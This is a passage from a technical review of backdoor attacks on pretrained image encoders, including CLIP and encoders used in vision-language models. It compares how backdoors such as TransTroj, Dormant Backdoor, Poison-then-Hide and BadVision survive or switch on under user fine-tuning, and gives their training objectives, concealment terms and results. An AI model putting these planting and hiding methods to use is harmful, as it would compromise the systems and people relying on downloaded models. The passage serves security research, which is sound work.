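The proof in *BadCLIP++* gives conditions under which a step of clean fine-tuning cannot raise the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works well. The intended conclusion is that fine-tuning does not weaken the backdoor. The abstract, however, describes a bound on the success rate instead of the loss. It says that clean fine-tuning and the backdoor have gradients in the same direction, "yielding a non-increasing upper bound on attack success rates". Taken literally, this would mean that fine-tuning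 cannot strengthen the backdoor.

The argument uses three average embeddings: $c_+$ for clean pictures of the target class, $c_-$ for other clean pictures, and $c_t$ for triggered pictures. Let $m$ be the distance between $c_+$ and $c_-$, and suppose $c_t$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $c_+$. A small change in the weights can shift embeddings more easily in some directions than in others, and $\kappa$ measures how uneven this is, with 1 meaning equally easy in all directions. The theorem states that if

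$$m > \kappa\, \varepsilon$$

then $g_c \cdot g_b \ge 0$, where $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor's loss. As an invented example, with $m = 0.6$ and $\kappa = 1$ the triggered pictures may be up to 0.6 from the target class. With $\kappa = 20$, they have to be within 0.03.

One step of size $\eta$ on clean data then changes the backdoor's loss by

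$$\Delta L_b \le -\eta\, (g_b \cdot g_c) + \tfrac{1}{2} K \eta^2 |g_c|^2$$

where $K$ limits the curvature of the backdoor's loss. The first term is the side effect of clean training that appeared in the analysis of inheritance, and the second allows for curvature. The right-hand side is zero or negative, so the backdoor's loss cannot rise, when $\eta$ is at most $2(g_b \cdot g_c)/(K|g_c|^2)$.

The inequality for a single step is standard calculus. The claim about the gradients is the weak point, because the proof does not use the gradients of CLIP's loss. It replaces the clean gradient with the vector from $c_-$ to $c_+$ and the backdoor gradient with the vector from $c_-$ to $c_t$. These vectors necessarily point in similar directions when $c_t$ is near $c_+$. The gradient of a real batch of web pictures depends on the pictures in it, which may include no bananas. The proof also assumes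 that a change in the weights shifts clean and triggered pictures in the same way, which excludes backdoors that run through units ordinary pictures do not activate.

Other assumptions are also demanding. The lemma that triggered embeddings shrink to a point assumes that the attacker can move each embedding directly, but at that stage of the attack he can change only the patch. The lemma that their centre moves to the target class assumes that the loss term for that distance can be driven to zero or nearly zero, which is close to assuming the result. Finally, the model must stay in a region where triggered pictures match their captions well. Liang and colleagues rely on the two extra terms in the attacker's training to keep it there, but the user's fine-tuning does not include those terms.

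In measurements of the real gradients for BadCLIP++, $g_b$ and $g_c$ had a positive product in 75.0% of batches, but their average cosine was 0.035, so they were close to perpendicular. After clean fine-tuning, the product was positive in 92.2% of batches. For the older BadCLIP it was positive in only 42.2%, but BadCLIP kept a success rate of 92.50% through the same fine-tuning. Alignment may help to explain why BadCLIP++ lost nothing, but a backdoor can evidently survive without it.

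The measured curvature also gives a rough limit on the step size for which the guarantee holds. With the largest curvature Liang and colleagues found, $1.6 \times 10^5$, the average cosine of 0.035, and two gradients assumed to be of equal length, the limit on $\eta$ is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Their fine-tuning used a learning rate of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the optimiser rescales each weight's step, but the calculation does not show that the guarantee covers the real training. The theorem also covers only one step, while the fine-tuning took more than 15,000. Even if the average loss falls, some triggered pictures may leave the target class. The 99.99% figure is good evidence that this backdoor survived this fine-tuning, and the theorem adds little to that evidence.

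### The results side by side

In the table, "before" means the success rate with the released weights and "after" the rate once the user has trained.

| Attack and model | Weights updated | Clean data | Learning rate | User's data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Backdoor | Some layers frozen | – | – | Similar to the attacker's | – | 99% |
| Latent Backdoor | All | – | – | Similar to the attacker's | – | 0% |
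| Latent Backdoor, ResNet-50 (Jin and colleagues) | All | UC Merced | – | Aerial photographs from another source | – | 0.14% (flip rate) |
| NeuBA, transformer (Wang and colleagues) | All | 50,000 pictures | 10⁻⁵ | CIFAR-10 | – | 81.95% |
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 (same study) | All | 50,000 pictures | 10⁻⁴ | CIFAR-10 | – | 9.81% |
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 (same study) | All | 3,680 pictures | 10⁻⁴ | Pet breeds | – | 81.28% |
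| TransTroj, ResNet-18 (same study) | All | 3,680 pictures | 10⁻⁴ | Pet breeds | – | 99.73% |
| TransTroj, CLIP (same study) | All | About 23,800 pictures | 10⁻⁵ | Caltech 256 | 100% (new classifier, frozen encoder) | 99.11% |
| BadEncoder, CLIP (Liang and colleagues) | All, both encoders | 100,000 pairs | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Same web collection | 88.97% | 53.21% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP (same study) | All, both encoders | 100,000 pairs | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Same web collection | 98.81% | 92.50% |
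| BadCLIP++, poisoned data only (same study) | All, both encoders | 100,000 pairs | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Same web collection | 98.92% | 93.41% |
| BadCLIP++, with control of training (same study) | All, both encoders | 100,000 pairs | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Same web collection | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Only the last four rows compare the same zero-shot task before and after fine-tuning. An encoder without a classifier has no success rate, so most of the other rows have no figure from before fine-tuning. The BadEncoder and TransTroj results on pet breeds are comparable in how the user trains, but one trigger is a patch and the other is a pattern over the whole picture. The doubt about NeuBA's training procedure applies to its row. Jin and colleagues' row uses the flip rate instead of the attack success rate.

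TransTroj and BadCLIP++ can't be fairly ranked from this table because their users fine-tuned under different conditions. The TransTroj user trained a new classifier on a new task, with a learning rate two to twenty times that of the BadCLIP++ user, who kept the zero-shot classifier and trained on the kind of data the model had just seen.

### Whether fine-tuning is a sufficient defence

Sha and colleagues (2022) titled their paper *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. Experiments support that claim for some attacks but not all. Training every layer removed Latent Backdoor, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18 it removed BadEncoder on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the same kind of training had almost no effect on TransTroj, and fine-tuning CLIP on the clean image-text pairs reduced BadEncoder's success rate by less than half and didn't reduce BadCLIP++'s.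 A user can't know which kind of backdoor her encoder has, if any, so she can't count on fine-tuning to remove it.

Users who fine-tune for a new task want to keep what the encoder has learned, so they choose a low learning rate and stop when accuracy levels off. Both choices also protect a backdoor. A defender trying to remove the backdoor can train harder and accept some loss of accuracy, or change the training data. Wang and colleagues tried a harsher defense, resetting the last layers of a ResNet-18 to random values before fine-tuning. The TransTroj attack kept a high success rate until they reset four layers, when it fell from 99.73% to 32.92%. Accuracy on pet breeds fell from 88.33% to 79.49%, a loss few users would accept.

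The training data can matter more than the amount of training. In Liang and colleagues' tests, BadCLIP's success rate was 92.50% after plain fine-tuning and 89.60% after CleanCLIP, a repair method that also compares altered copies of each picture and caption. CleanerCLIP, which adds artificially recombined examples, reduced it to 1.61%, but BadCLIP++ still reached 96.32% under the same defence. That figure contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports a success rate above 99.90% for BadCLIP++ under all nineteen defences. Other kinds of fine-tuning may therefore work where ordinary fine-tuning fails, but a repair that works on one attack may fail on its successor.

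The small scale of these experiments also limits what they can establish. Wang and colleagues' longest training run was twenty passes over 50,000 images, and Liang and colleagues' tests used ten passes over 100,000 pairs. Each amounts to a million examples, whereas twenty passes over ImageNet would be about 26 million. NeuBA's collapse between the second pass and the twelfth shows that a backdoor can look durable for a while and then fade, so a flat curve over a million examples doesn't establish what would happen over 26 million. Both teams also used a single learning rate for each network, so their results don't show what would happen at ten times that rate.

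Most of the tasks also used images similar to those the encoder was pretrained on. Wang and colleagues' users classified everyday objects, animals and traffic signs, and each task included the attacker's target class. None classified tissue samples or satellite images, which require the encoder to change more. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* also tests only one round of fine-tuning. Fergus's wildlife classifier was the third model in its line, and each round of training changes the encoder further. It is not known whether TransTroj would survive two or three rounds by different people using different images.

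## Experiments in which fine-tuning switches the backdoor on

TransTroj and BadCLIP++ work as soon as the attacker releases the encoder. An attacker can also release an encoder in which the trigger does almost nothing until the user fine-tunes the encoder. The embedding $t$ of a triggered picture then starts far from the reference embedding $r$, and training on clean pictures moves $t$ close to $r$. This attack relies on the drift caused by fine-tuning, which usually endangers a backdoor.

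One small step of clean training changes a triggered picture's score $s$ for the target class by about $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta s \cdot \nabla_\theta L$. With an ordinary backdoor, the sign of the dot product is largely due to chance. For a fine-tuning-activated backdoor, the attacker looks for weights that make it negative, so that the updates that make the user's classifier more accurate also strengthen the backdoor. The attacker doesn't have the user's pictures, so he simulates the fine-tuning on stand-in pictures and adjusts the weights until it strengthens the backdoor. Researchers disagree about how closely the stand-ins must resemble the user's data.

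### Hibernated Backdoor

Ning, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hibernated Backdoor*, imagined a company that obtains a face-recognition model, checks it for backdoors and installs it on customers' devices, where each customer fine-tunes it on private photographs. Fine-tuning activates the backdoor after the company's check, and the company never sees the customers' versions. The customers lack the skill and computing power to test the models themselves.

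The attacker repeats three training steps. The first trains the model on clean pictures. The second adjusts the weights to increase the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between two gradients, one from a clean picture and one from the same picture with the trigger and the target label. The third trains the model on triggered pictures with their correct labels, which makes the trigger inactive again. The attacker intends a later update on clean pictures to include part of the update that would plant the backdoor.

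High mutual information between two gradients doesn't guarantee that clean fine-tuning will strengthen the backdoor. Gradients that always point in opposite directions also have high mutual information, but a clean update would then weaken the backdoor. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trigger had a success rate of 0.16% before fine-tuning, about the same as on a clean model, and 98.22% afterwards. A hundred clean pictures were enough to activate the backdoor. On CIFAR10 and on ten-class subsets of ImageNet and a face dataset, the activated backdoor had success rates between 90.23% and 98.96%. The success rate also rose slightly as the user trained more layers, whereas Latent Backdoor needs most layers frozen.

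Ning and colleagues also built a version that switches on only when the model is fine-tuned on a particular kind of data, such as digits with a white border. The attack succeeded 4.97% of the time when 40% of the fine-tuning pictures had the border, 57.34% when 80% did, and 99.84% when all of them did. A company that fine-tuned a test copy on ordinary digits would not have noticed the backdoor.

In all these experiments, the attacker had pictures like the user's, and the model already had the user's classes. People who download an encoder usually have classes of their own. Jin and colleagues tested Hibernated Backdoor under those conditions, using encoders pretrained on ImageNet and fully fine-tuned on RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 12.30% on a ResNet-50 and 2.10% on CLIP. Picking one of the 45 classes at random would give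 a rate of 2.2%.

### Dormant Backdoor

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, presented at a conference in 2026, claim to need no knowledge of the user's task at all. Their attacker simulates $k$ steps of the user's training on a public dataset. Starting from the weights $\theta_0$ that he intends to release, he computes

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \alpha\, \nabla L(\theta_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

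where $L$ is the ordinary classification loss. The final weights $\theta_k$ depend on $\theta_0$ through a chain of differentiable steps, so the attacker can work out how a change to the released weights would alter the model after training. He then adjusts $\theta_0$ and a faint trigger $\delta$ together to minimise

$$L(x+\delta,\, y_t;\, \theta_k) \;+\; \lambda_u\, L(x,\, y;\, \theta_k) \;+\; \lambda_s\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{clean}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$$

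The first term, which Li and colleagues call lethality, rewards classifying triggered pictures as the target class $y_t$ after the simulated training. The utility term rewards correct labels for clean pictures, also after the simulated training. The stealth term penalises any difference between the output probabilities of the released weights and those of the original model.

In the main test, the attacker used only ImageNet. The altered CLIP was a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, and the user adapted it with LoRA on 16 labelled pictures per class.

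| User's dataset | Success before adaptation | Success after | Accuracy, clean CLIP | Accuracy, altered CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.13% | 99.16% | 96.26% | 95.64% |
| Flowers102 | 0.11% | 99.19% | 90.63% | 88.86% |
| Food101 | 0.61% | 99.63% | 84.88% | 85.23% |
| OxfordPets | 0.12% | 99.58% | 92.36% | 92.03% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.24% | 99.67% | 75.56% | 76.71% |

The success rates presumably exclude pictures of the target class. About one picture in 37 in the pet dataset shows any given breed, so a model that ignored the trigger would otherwise have scored well above 0.12%. In a second test, the attacker used half of each dataset's classes and the user trained on the other half. The success rate was again under 1% before adaptation and above 99% afterward. The success rate of a simple patch backdoor instead fell after adaptation, from 91.16% to 4.49% on Caltech101,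 when the attacker had only ImageNet.

It is less clear why the backdoor stays inactive before adaptation. As written, the stealth term compares the two models only on clean pictures, where an ordinary backdoor also behaves normally. But the term evidently matters, because without it the trigger already succeeded 99.21% of the time before adaptation. Matching the original model's exact probabilities may keep the weights close enough to the original to suppress the trigger as well, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

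The simulation matters more for concealing the backdoor than for its final effect. When Li and colleagues removed the simulation, the backdoor still had a success rate of 94.32% after adaptation, but its rate before adaptation was already 84.95%. They don't report how the trigger performs on an untampered CLIP given the same LoRA training. With the simulation, the low success rates before adaptation show that the trigger doesn't fool the released model, but it might still fool a clean model after adaptation.

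Li and colleagues also varied the user's fine-tuning method. The attack's success rate was 96.50% with full fine-tuning, 94.14% with prompt tuning, and 99.10% when LoRA training lasted 50 passes instead of 20. These figures probably don't come from the harder test with ImageNet alone, because the comparison's default result matches that of the Caltech101 test, in which attacker and user split one dataset's classes. The prompt-tuning result is puzzling if the user trained only CLIP's text prompts, because every picture's embedding would stay the same and the new class prompts alone would have to make the model classify pictures of many different things as one class.

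### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker has a small dataset for the same kind of task and that the user trains every weight. The attack has three stages.

In the first experiment, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean encoder on his own data. He then searches for a faint pattern that makes these copies predict the target class but has little effect on the original encoder. Using only one copy gave unreliable results, and using more than about five added little benefit.

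In the second stage, he trains the encoder to recognise the classes in his dataset and to assign triggered pictures to the target class. Two penalties keep its outputs and weights near those of the original encoder. The third stage hides the backdoor with the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; 2 + z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where $z_{\text{target}}$ is a triggered picture's score for the target class and $z_{\text{other}}$ its highest score for any other class. If the scores are 5 and 4, the penalty is 3, and it reaches zero only when another class leads by 2. Unlike the stealth term in Dormant Backdoor, this penalty acts directly on triggered pictures.

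On a ResNet-50 with RESISC as the task and "parking lot" as the target, the success rate was 99.51% after the second stage, 0.01% after hiding, and 87.05% after the user's full fine-tuning. On CLIP it rose from 6.11% to 60.41%. (This was a version of CLIP's image encoder that had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet.)

The 0.01% is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. The ResNet-50 labelled 92.21% of RESISC pictures correctly before the hiding stage but only 2.09% after it, no better than guessing among 45 classes. A model that can't recognise parking lots may rarely predict that class, even if its encoder already gives triggered pictures unusual embeddings. A linear probe on the frozen encoder would be a better test, but Jin and colleagues don't report one.

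Another experiment tested whether the backdoor carries over to data from a different source. The attacker used RESISC, and the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, another collection of aerial photographs that also has a class for parking lots.

| Encoder | Success rate | Flip rate | Best flip rate of any earlier targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.11% | 87.46% | 17.93% |
| CLIP | 61.04% | 48.91% | 0.62% |
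| DINOv2 | 55.78% | 39.74% | 5.29% |

The backdoor therefore works on two of the encoders that people actually download, though much less reliably than on a ResNet-50. The estimate of CLIP's flip rate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of ±17 points over five runs.

### The same attacks measured two ways

In another test, the user fine-tuned the encoder on tissue images from three hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset and then classified images from a fourth. The target class was "no tumour", so a successful attack makes the classifier miss a cancer. The table includes FAB, an attack first designed for language models.

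| Attack | ResNet-50, success rate | ResNet-50, flip rate | DINOv2, success rate | DINOv2, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.94% | 71.81% | 71.54% | 40.47% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 88.34% | 63.26% | 48.73% | 13.94% |
| FAB | 87.75% | 58.34% | 51.66% | 23.15% |
| Latent Backdoor | 57.02% | 1.89% | 33.87% | 2.49% |

Latent Backdoor seems more than half as effective as Poison-then-Hide when measured by success rate on ResNet-50, but it is only about 1/38 as effective when measured by flip rate.

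Poison-then-Hide has a smaller advantage in flip rate on Camelyon17 than on aerial photographs. Its lead over Hibernated Backdoor on ResNet-50 is 8.55 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. In a separate comparison of success rates over ten paired runs, its advantage was statistically significant on ResNet-50 but not on CLIP. Camelyon17 has only two classes, so an attack that merely confuses the classifier has a fair chance of producing the target label. This is much less likely with the 21 classes of UC Merced.

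### Where Poison-then-Hide fails

Jin and colleagues tested the limits of their attack by keeping the classes the same and changing the style of the images. The attacker planted a backdoor using house numbers from SVHN, with the digit 2 as the target. The user's data was either house numbers or handwritten digits from MNIST.

| User trains on | Tested on | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Flip rate |
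|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.37% | 54.10% | 45.22% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.18% | 11.55% | 1.07% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.39% | 10.37% | 0.04% |

The attacker in this experiment knew every class the user would have, including the target, and the attack still failed. The second row uses the same fine-tuned models as the first. Fine-tuning had activated the backdoor in them, but the trigger hardly worked when added to handwritten digits. The association the encoder learned must therefore depend on both the trigger and the kind of picture behind it.

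The amount of clean data the user had was less of an obstacle. The attacker, with 3,000 pictures, still had a success rate of 55.29% on house numbers against a user with about 200 times as many. But the attack can fail if the user trains on clean, correctly labeled copies of the pictures the attacker poisoned. When the user's data included none of those pictures, the flip rate was 99.64%. When it included a quarter or half of them, the rate averaged between 45% and 50% but varied enormously between runs, and when it included all of them, the rate was zero. An attacker who takes pictures from a popular public dataset therefore risks having the user accidentally remove the backdoor.

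That result also suggests that the altered weights contribute a good deal to the attack. If the trigger pattern alone were enough, a few hundred more clean pictures would be unlikely to eliminate its effect. As with TransTroj, though, the researchers don't report how the optimised trigger performs on a clean encoder after the same fine-tuning. That comparison would help show how much the pattern contributes by itself, since the first stage searches for one that fools such models.

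The only evidence on parameter-efficient training comes from one LoRA run on a ResNet-18, again with house numbers. The attack's success rate was 54.98%, nearly the same as with full fine-tuning in the same setting. Jin and colleagues don't give a flip rate for the LoRA run, but it would be around 45% if the two measures were related as in the table above. On this task, the earlier attacks did about as well as Poison-then-Hide. After full fine-tuning, the success rate was 52.33% for FAB and 53.81% for Hibernated Backdoor.

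### Why clean training activates the backdoor

Jin and colleagues attribute much of their attack's success to training the encoder on a task like the user's while planting the backdoor. They saved copies of a ResNet-50 at different points in the second stage, when the backdoor was already strong but accuracy on aerial photographs was still rising. The attack tended to succeed more often after fine-tuning in copies with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.54. They argue that the backdoor then uses the same features as the task, so clean training preserves it. But the more accurate copies had also trained for longer on triggered pictures, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The correlation was negative for Hibernated Backdoor.

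They also derive a condition under which simulated training predicts the real thing. Let $d_0$ be the distance between the simulated and real weights at the start and $d_T$ the distance after $T$ steps. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference between the gradients from the attacker's data and the user's, and $K$ a limit on how fast the gradient changes with the weights. Then

$$d_T \le (1+\eta K)^T d_0 + \frac{\rho}{K}\Big[(1+\eta K)^T - 1\Big]$$

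If the trigger works on the simulated model with a large enough margin relative to $d_T$, it also works on the user's model. The attacker needs to know enough about the task to keep $\rho$ small, which requires the two datasets to push the weights in similar directions.

The bound grows exponentially with the number of training steps, so it is of little use for long training. With an invented value of $\eta K = 0.01$, for example, the factor $(1+\eta K)^T$ is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how clean training reactivates the backdoor, and they rely on the experiments for that.

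### BadBone and the learned border

In the *BadBone* attack (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the downloaded weights stay the same after release. The attack applies to visual prompt learning, in which the user freezes a whole pretrained classifier and trains only a border of coloured pixels around every picture. The classifier still produces scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a fixed table assigns one ImageNet class to each of the user's classes. One ImageNet class might stand for "airplane" and another for "automobile".

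The attacker alternates between two phases. In the first, he trains a border on his own data, as the user will later do. In the second, he freezes the border and trains the model to give the target label when a picture has both the border and the trigger. In this phase he also trains it on clean pictures from the task and on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so that it stays accurate on both. The trigger is a white square covering about 0.2% of the picture.

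The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 after the user has trained her own border. EuroSAT consists of satellite images.

| User's task | Success rate, clean model | Success rate, altered model | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.44% | 98.66% | 51.58% | 91.04% |
| House numbers | 22.96% | 99.19% | 57.91% | 93.16% |
| EuroSAT | 10.68% | 96.92% | 75.68% | 95.48% |

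The altered model is far more accurate than the original because the attacker has already trained it on the user's task. A user who compared the two would choose the altered one unless she also noticed that its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 76.15% to about 72%.

Yang and colleagues say that the backdoor needs both the learned border and the trigger. As evidence, they report that without a border, the trigger sent 0.10% of ImageNet pictures to the target class, the same as on a clean model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports this figure along with a success rate of close to 99% after customisation, but the first figure is for ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes and the second is for tasks with ten classes. A direct test of whether the border is needed would add the trigger to CIFAR-10 pictures without the border.

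The paper also reports inconsistent numbers. It gives an error rate of 24.16% on triggered ImageNet pictures for both the clean and the altered ResNet-50. But the altered model's accuracy of 72.03% means that it misclassifies 27.97% of ImageNet pictures without the trigger. Adding a white square is unlikely to make a model more accurate, so the altered model's entry may repeat the clean model's result by mistake.

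The exact form of the border seems to matter little. When the user trained a fixed patch of pixels instead, the success rate on a ResNet-18 was still 97.28%. The model may therefore be responding mainly to the trigger on a certain kind of picture, such as a small image enlarged to fit, and only slightly to the border.

BadBone's attacker needs to know the task fairly well. When STL-10 photographs were substituted for CIFAR-10, which has most of the same classes, the attack's success rate was 97.64%. With photographs of faces, the rate was 79.26%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell to 11.50%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A model that inaccurate could label most pictures "automobile" with or without a trigger. The attack also relies on the user following the provider's table of classes, and Yang and colleagues concede that it may work less well if she makes her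 own. They have not tested the attack on CLIP.

### How much the attacker has to know

Dormant Backdoor and Poison-then-Hide seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues report success rates above 99% for an attacker who has only ImageNet, while Jin and colleagues' attack fails when handwritten digits replace house numbers. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

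| | Dormant Backdoor | Poison-then-Hide | BadBone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user trains | LoRA weights, in the main tests | Every weight, in the main tests | A border of pixels |
| Attacker's data | ImageNet, or other classes from the user's dataset | Pictures from the same kind of task | Pictures from the same or a similar dataset |
| Target class | The first class in the user's dataset | A class in both datasets | A class in the provider's table |
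| Result with the least similar data | 99.16% to 99.67% success | 0.04% flip rate | 79.26% success, but a useless classifier |

The user's training was much lighter in the Dormant Backdoor experiments. On Caltech101, 16 pictures per class for 20 passes comes to about 32,000 training examples, compared with a million in the longest TransTroj tests. Lighter training leaves the encoder closer to the weights the attacker chose. This can't be the whole explanation, because Poison-then-Hide reached only 55% in its LoRA run, although that run used a much smaller network.

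The attackers' data probably matter more. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of everyday things, and all five of Li and colleagues' user datasets consist of ordinary photographs, so an attacker with ImageNet already has pictures much like the users'. House numbers are a far narrower collection, and handwritten digits look very different from them. The results are compatible if a broad set of photographs can stand in for most other photographs but not for images of a different kind. Li and colleagues didn't test aerial photographs, tissue images or handwriting, so their experiments don't support a claim about arbitrary tasks.

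A more basic objection is that a targeted attack has to produce a particular label, and an attacker who knows nothing about the user's classes can't name one. Li and colleagues used the first class in each dataset as the target. That class is tench, a fish, in ImageNet's standard list, and apple pie in Food101 if its classes are ordered alphabetically. They don't explain how a backdoor made with ImageNet alone produces a label that ImageNet doesn't contain.

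With CLIP, an attacker who knew that the user had a class for apple pie could compute the embedding of a sentence about apple pie and move the embeddings of triggered pictures towards it, but this requires knowing something about the task. Li and colleagues justify their approach by arguing that a common concept such as "dog" has similar embeddings in different datasets. If so, the attacker wouldn't need the user's pictures, much as Wang and colleagues' sunflower backdoor worked on three datasets, but the attack would work only on users who have a class for dogs. If the user trains a new classifier, the attacker can't rely on a class's position in the list either, because he doesn't know which class she will put first.

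In a fairer test of the claim, the attacker would fix the target concept before releasing the encoder and have access only to ImageNet. Users would then fully fine-tune CLIP or DINOv2 on aerial photographs and tissue images as well as on pets. For tasks without the target concept, the experimenters would also have to record which labels the triggered pictures receive.

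## Experiments on vision-language models and robot policies

A classifier can only output one of its classes, so a backdoor can at most make it choose the wrong one. A vision-language model describes pictures in sentences and answers questions about them, and a robot policy turns camera images into movements. An attacker can do more damage with a backdoored encoder in these systems, but also has to control much more of the encoder's output.

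### How a language model receives an image

The classifiers in the earlier experiments used one embedding for the whole picture, but a vision-language model usually takes a separate embedding for each small patch. For example, the small Spanish-language cybersecurity model in *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) uses a SigLIP encoder, which divides a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into 27 rows of 27 patches and outputs an embedding of 1,152 numbers for each of the 729 patches. A small network, the connector, converts each embedding into 2,048 numbers, the same length as the language model's embeddings for pieces of text. The language model then processes the 729 converted embeddings, called visual tokens, together with the text of the question and produces the answer one piece at a time.

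As with a classifier, if a triggered picture gets exactly the same patch embeddings as some other picture, the model gives the same answers about both, whatever connector and language model the developer chose. When the embeddings are only close, a version of the inheritance condition applies. Let $Z_t$ be the full list of patch embeddings for the triggered picture and $Z_r$ the list for the picture it imitates. Suppose that, given $Z_r$, the most likely next word leads its nearest rival by a score of $m$, and that this lead can change no faster than a rate $K$ as the embeddings move. The next word stays the same if

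$$|Z_t - Z_r| < \frac{m}{K}$$

The condition must hold separately for each word of the answer. When two words fit almost equally well, such as "rug" and "carpet", $m$ is small and the wording may change. This hardly matters if the attacker only wants the model to describe a cat that is not in the image.

### Which developers freeze the encoder

This argument assumes that developers don't change the encoder after the attacker releases it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that the developers of LLaVA and MiniGPT, two widely used families of open models, kept their encoders frozen throughout training.

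Papers disagree about how often developers freeze the image encoder when they build a vision-language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) says developers build most current vision-language models by training the encoder and the language model together. But *LeVLJEPA* (2026) says one of the main current uses of image encoders is as the frozen front end of such a model, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that developers often freeze encoders throughout training. None of these papers counts how many models use each approach.

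Examples from 2026 include both approaches. The cybersecurity model's developers freeze its encoder by default, partly because this halves the memory needed for intermediate results. *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) describes a navigation system that keeps both a SigLIP encoder and its connector frozen. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* reports an experiment that trains only a 50-million-parameter connector between an encoder and a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters.

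Other developers have found reasons to train the encoder. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, further training of the Gemma 4 encoder greatly improved results on tasks that combine images and text, although earlier comparisons by other teams had mixed results. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compares two robot policies built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one with a frozen encoder and one with a trained encoder. The frozen version scored 38% to 49% lower on a measure intended to predict how well a policy will work. Frozen encoders are still in use, but a user can't assume that a recent model has one.

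### BadVision

Liu and Zhang designed their attack, BadVision, for frozen encoders. The attacker picks one target image, such as a photograph of a cat on a rug, and makes the encoder represent every triggered picture as that image. He needs the clean encoder and some unlabelled pictures (5,000 in the main experiments), but he doesn't need to know which language model will use the encoder.

Let $f$ be the clean encoder, $x_r$ the target image, $x$ a picture from the collection and $s$ the cosine similarity. In the first stage the attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a faint pattern $\delta$ that maximises

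$$\operatorname{mean}_x\; s\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_r)\big)$$

The pattern may change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the same pattern has to work on every picture. In the second stage he keeps $\delta$ fixed and trains an altered encoder $f'$ to maximise

$$\operatorname{mean}_x\Big[\, s\big(f'(x+\delta),\, f(x_r)\big) + \lambda_1\, s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big) + \lambda_2\, s\big(f'(x+\nu),\, f(x+\nu)\big) \Big]$$

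The first stage and the first two terms of the second stage closely resemble TransTroj. In the third term, $\nu$ is a decoy, a different pattern that the attacker keeps recomputing so that it pulls the embeddings of many pictures together. The altered encoder has to respond to the decoy as the clean encoder would, which is meant to hide the backdoor from scanners.

TransTroj uses the average embedding of ten pictures as its target, which is enough to get a class label. BadVision uses a single image as its target because the attacker wants the language model to describe details of that image, such as the colours and the background.

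Liu and Zhang attacked LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder and MiniGPT-4's EVA encoder. They asked each model to caption triggered pictures and counted an attack as successful when the caption mentioned the main subject of the target image. The table gives averages over five datasets. "Pattern alone" is an optimised pattern of the same strength, added to pictures given to an untampered encoder.

| Model | Attack | Similarity of triggered pictures to target | Similarity of clean pictures to their original embeddings | Success rate |
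|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 0.29 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Pattern alone | 0.56 | – | 25% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | BadEncoder | 0.59 | 0.55 | 2.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | BadVision | 0.85 | 0.95 | 100% |
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 0.50 | – | – |
| MiniGPT-4 | Pattern alone | 0.54 | – | 2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | BadEncoder | 0.72 | 0.87 | 99.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | BadVision | 0.76 | 0.87 | 98.8% |

The rows for the pattern alone give the untampered baseline that is missing for TransTroj, and they show that most of BadVision's effect comes from the altered weights. The comparison isn't perfect, because Liu and Zhang adapted this pattern from another team's attack, so it may differ from BadVision's own trigger. They call the pattern ineffective, which is fair for MiniGPT-4 but less so for LLaVA-1.5. On VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, the pattern alone succeeded 53% of the time, perhaps because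 many of those pictures are blurred or poorly framed.

Every caption mentioned the target, although a similarity of 0.85 is not especially close. For embeddings of equal length, it leaves a distance of about 0.55 times that length. The language model evidently still describes a cat when the embeddings contain a lot of error.

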